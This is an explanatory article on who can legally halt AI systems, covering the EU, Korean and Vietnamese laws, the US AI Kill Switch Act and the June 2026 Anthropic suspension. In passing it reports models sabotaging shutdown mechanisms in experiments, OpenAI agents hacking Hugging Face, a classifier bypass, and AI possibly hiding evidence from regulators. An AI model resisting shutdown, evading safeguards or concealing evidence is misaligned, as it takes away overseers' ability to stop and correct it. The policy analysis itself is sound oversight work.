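The developer is well placed to stop an agent because its staff understand the system, can see the agent's reasoning and can halt a job in seconds. But on 27 June, staff with that access looked at an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI says it is now setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Requiring approval from someone outside the project would protect against a team restarting too soon because it wants to get back to work.

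In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed independent evaluators from outside the company, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement. Perez points out that these plans concern the pace of development and do not specify the conditions for stopping a system that is already running. Much like the monitor before Control Room, an evaluator who can only advise can raise an alarm but depends on someone else to act on it.

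Outside reviewers also depend on what the company lets them see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to investigate the July incident, but only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the company's response from 19 July onwards, the parts of the incident that reveal most about its ability to stop its own agents. Evaluators who worked inside the company all year could have seen both.

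A company could give such evaluators a failsafe's powers by letting them pause any run for, say, 48 hours without the company's consent. They would need their own access to the monitor's alerts and to Control Room, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss them for using that access. A separate body could decide whether the run resumed, to keep the evaluators from steering the research with repeated pauses. Companies could agree to this voluntarily, but a company that can withdraw its consent still controls the switch unless a government can order the halt.

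## The legal power to stop an AI system

A government can act as a failsafe when a company won't stop its own system. It can order a halt without running the system itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration did this in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence. Boeing then redesigned the software, and the agency decided whether the aircraft could fly again.

Governments have fewer powers of this kind over AI. According to Perez, no American law written for AI lets an official halt a system that is already running. When the US government forced a company to withdraw two AI models in June 2026, it used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to technology.

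### Four questions about a stop

Perez argues that a stop button is of little use until the law has settled four questions:

1. **What can be stopped?** This includes how quickly it can stop and what harm the stop might do.
2. **Who may stop it?** Someone needs the authority to act, even if others object.
3. **On what evidence?** The law can require proof of harm or accept a warning sign.
4. **Whose knowledge counts?** Sometimes a bystander can judge the danger, and sometimes only an expert can.

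All four answers are simple for an escalator, but people may still fail to stop it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

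The question of who may stop a system is harder to answer for an AI agent. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent controls a kitchen oven and lets it overheat while only a child is nearby. The child can see the danger but has no account to stop the agent with. California's refinery rules address a similar gap by letting any employee recommend a shutdown and giving the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

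It can also be unclear what to stop. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. Different companies often control them, so stopping the agent in one place may not stop its work in another. Stopping it can't recall a payment or message it has already sent.

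The AI may also affect the evidence a regulator relies on. Anthropic's safety policy warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and might be very good at hiding evidence. A regulator who relied on those assessments would depend on the AI for information, like a grid failsafe that reads the voltage from the AI's data feed.

### What stopped AI systems that did harm

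Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents using his written rules. He resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, which included judging some cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

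Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. The other 241 stopped in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

People and institutions therefore made most of the stops, and the device that "kill switch" usually brings to mind made the fewest.

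For each of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez also asked whether a stop had been possible. In 340, one was available but nobody used it. He classified 506 of the other 632 as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking technology. Technology was the more common gap, however, for systems that acted with little supervision (30 of 35 cases) and for physical harm (51 of 64).

The 80% figure comes from a database of reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm may never be reported, so the figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous AI systems that keep running. It is also hard to distinguish a stop from a late reaction. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash as a stop, but not a shopping centre's decision to withdraw its security robots within days of one hitting a child.

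In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only about 60%. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the answers in five.

The finding that authority was usually missing is even weaker, because deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms automatically counted as legal gaps under Perez's rules. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. This is an extreme assumption, but Perez says the finding depends heavily on how he classified such content. The results for physical harm and unsupervised systems are more relevant to a failsafe, though they are based on far fewer cases.

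### The laws that provide for a stop

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven. The proportion is low partly because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and others are voluntary. More importantly, only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation.

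Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a system the Act classifies as high-risk be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The supplier must build in this ability. A company that uses the system must suspend use if it has reason to think that using it as instructed could still create a risk.

Regulators can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but no public authority can use the stop button. The Act also doesn't define a safe state or specify who may approve a restart. The company using the system usually decides whether the danger is serious enough to stop it, but may lack the information to judge.

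Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that an AI agent isn't necessarily high-risk under the Act, so some agents may never be required to have a stop button. They consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems intended to run largely unsupervised.

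Under Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt the shutdown function, so a company that ignored the recommendation might not have one to activate.

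Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no organisation is dedicated to it. A newer Korean law on AI took effect in January 2026. It lets the minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation, and it provides for research into how emergency shutdown might work, but it adds no power to halt a running system.

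Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies can require them to suspend or recall it.

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would create a similar power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. According to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

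The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. Perez notes that the bill also sets a computing power threshold. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the incidents that could trigger an order include loss of control over an AI and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

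These triggers may come too late. An official who believed a model was about to help someone attack a water supply might have to wait for the attack. But requiring an actual incident leaves less room for orders based on speculation or politics.

Ted Lieu said in August that Congress had to pass the bill before the end of the year (Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill had not become law by early October. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers hadn't agreed on any national framework for AI. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September covers internal controls and audits, but Perez found nothing in it about halting an AI system.

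| Law or bill | Who can order or carry out a stop | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stop button and duty to suspend | The company using the system | When it has reason to think there is a risk | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
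| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and government agencies | After a serious incident | In force |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident the bill covers | Introduced in July 2026 |

### Keeping the stop out of the agent's hands

An order to stop achieves little if the agent can ignore it. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. When the researchers moved this instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's message, most models became more likely to resist.

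Perez concludes that a legal stop must rely on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or bypass. Separate software should also check the sender's identity and authority, so that the agent doesn't decide whether a command is valid.

International guidance has also begun to cover stopping AI systems. The latest edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It also concludes that no single company can make agents reliable and secure, because developers, users, cloud providers and open-source projects share the responsibility. The guidance isn't binding, so a government that wanted all of these parties to join in a halt would still need a law or a contract.

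### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 had *classifiers*, programs that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent them to a weaker model.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

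Neither side's case was unreasonable. The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. The classifiers separated the public model from the restricted one, so a bypass could give anyone abilities that Anthropic had meant to reserve for a few trusted users. If officials had waited for proof of harm, they might have acted only after someone had used those abilities in an attack.

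Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. If Anthropic was right about the other models, withdrawing these two would have done little to stop an attacker and would have considerably harmed legitimate users. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

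Outsiders can't settle the dispute because, as Perez points out, the government published neither the directive nor a specific national-security finding. An executive order signed a week earlier gave no clear authority for the directive. That order set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government, and stated that nothing in that part authorised compulsory approval.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government checked that it worked. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

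### When a restart condition becomes direction

Halting an AI system gives a regulator little control over what the system does, but setting the conditions for restarting it can give the regulator a lot. Suppose a regulator halts the AI that runs a power grid because testers have found a way to make it cut off power to a hospital. The regulator could let the AI restart once the testers' method no longer works. The company would choose the repair, and the AI's goals would stay the same. But if the regulator also required the AI to buy more power from gas plants, the regulator would be directing how the grid is run. The company would probably agree, because it would lose money every day it refused.

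Based on what is publicly known, the June restart was closer to the first case, because the government had pointed to a particular fault and Anthropic got its models back after fixing it. The 737 MAX likewise returned to service only after the regulator accepted a repair.

The suspension still had some influence over what the models did. A new classifier changes which requests a model answers, and it may block honest security researchers along with attackers. The government could also have rejected one classifier after another until it got the behaviour it wanted, just as someone can select a plan by repeatedly vetoing the alternatives. Nothing Perez describes would have prevented this, since the directive was secret and no law limited the conditions.

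Perez also mentions a commitment to protocols for future releases. Depending on its terms, that commitment could give the government a say over models it has no evidence against yet.

The threat of a halt may have influenced other companies too. Later in June, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request, although it protested and its agreements with the government were voluntary. It may have had other reasons to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order.

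The June suspension therefore didn't clearly turn a power to stop into a power to direct, but it left the government free to do so. A condition for restarting stays closer to a failsafe if it concerns only the danger that justified the halt, specifies the result the company must achieve rather than how to achieve it, and doesn't change after the company has met it. Somebody other than the official who ordered the halt should also be able to decide whether the company has met the condition.

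### Doubts about human overseers

Many AI laws rely on a person to notice the danger and intervene. Perez summarises research on three reasons why this person may fail:

- People tend to trust a machine even when it is wrong.
- They may also overrule it when it is right, especially if they have come to distrust it.
- Their attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them.

The third problem is particularly serious for a failsafe because its overseer will have almost nothing to do if the rest of the system works well.

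In 2022, Ben Green published a study of 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. According to Perez, Green concluded that the policies made the algorithms seem legitimate by promising a check that people can't perform. A ministry might defend a faulty benefits algorithm by saying that an official approves every decision, even if the official almost always accepts what the algorithm recommends.

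An official who reviews benefit decisions, like Green's subjects, has to spot individual mistakes, while the operator of an off-switch may only have to recognise an emergency. Even then, training and a clear rule don't guarantee that the operator will act. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

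A human overseer can take the blame for a system they couldn't control. Scholars call such a person a "liability sponge". If a company can blame an operator who had ten seconds to understand a warning, it has less reason to build a better failsafe.

Perez argues that a stop shouldn't always depend on a person, and that sometimes the machine should stop itself first and call someone afterwards. People would then need a way to review the halt and end it.

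### Rules for ordering and ending a halt

Perez proposes an emergency power over the companies that run an AI's infrastructure, such as cloud providers and the services that connect agents to their tools. A public authority could order them to interrupt a particular activity to prevent serious and imminent harm. The order would have to:

- identify the activity and limit disruption to other users
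- give reasons
- expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary
- set the conditions for a restart and name who can certify that the company has met them

The affected companies could ask for a quick review of the halt. Everyone needed to carry it out would agree on a plan before the AI went into use, so that a cloud provider and a model developer wouldn't have to work out who does what during an emergency.

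Whether a halt has an expiry date determines who has to act if nobody can prove that the AI is safe or dangerous. A halt with an expiry date ends unless the government can justify it again, while one without continues until the company persuades the government to end it. An expiry date protects companies from an official who keeps finding new objections, but a dangerous AI might restart because the government couldn't gather its evidence in time.

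The AI Kill Switch Act includes some of these protections. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to decide. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it, so a company couldn't delay an urgent halt by objecting. But Perez found no time limit on the order and no conditions for a restart, the two protections that would do most to keep the government from using a halt to direct the system.

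An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Any such power also needs evidence from sources besides the developer. Hospitals and banks may notice a fault in an AI before its developer does, but under the EU AI Act they must report a serious incident to the developer first. Perez would have them tell the regulator at the same time. If they had credible evidence that a stop was needed, the regulator would have to decide whether to order one and give its reasons. He would also give outside evaluators a legal right to inspect models and challenge a company's findings. Under the voluntary arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, the evaluators' access would depend on a contract.

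### Fallbacks that work without AI

Even a lawful and well-timed order may fail, or it may work but leave people without a service they need. In another of Perez's scenarios, an AI diverts electricity to its own computers and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants take days to recover after the AI is halted, so the country needs another source of water in the meantime.

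Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going during an AI-related interruption. The minimum would differ between sectors. A hospital, for example, might not be able to offer every appointment, but it would still have to sort patients by urgency. Requiring a minimum service would also make officials more willing to order a halt.

Equipment that an AI controls would have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present could use without a password. The child in the kitchen could then turn off the oven. As with the escalator button, people would sometimes use the stop needlessly, and it would help only with dangers that someone present could interrupt.

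Other measures limit the permanent changes an AI can make before anyone stops it. A bank could hold large transfers for an hour, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable for a month. Perez would use such delays only for actions harmful enough to justify them, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. Institutions would also keep copies of essential records where the AI couldn't reach them, and test whether they could restore their systems from those copies.

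The regulator would need its own fallback for when it has to stop an AI model its staff use. If they relied on the model to read incident reports and draft orders, stopping it could take away the tool they needed to manage the emergency. They might then hesitate to stop it, even with good evidence that it was dangerous.
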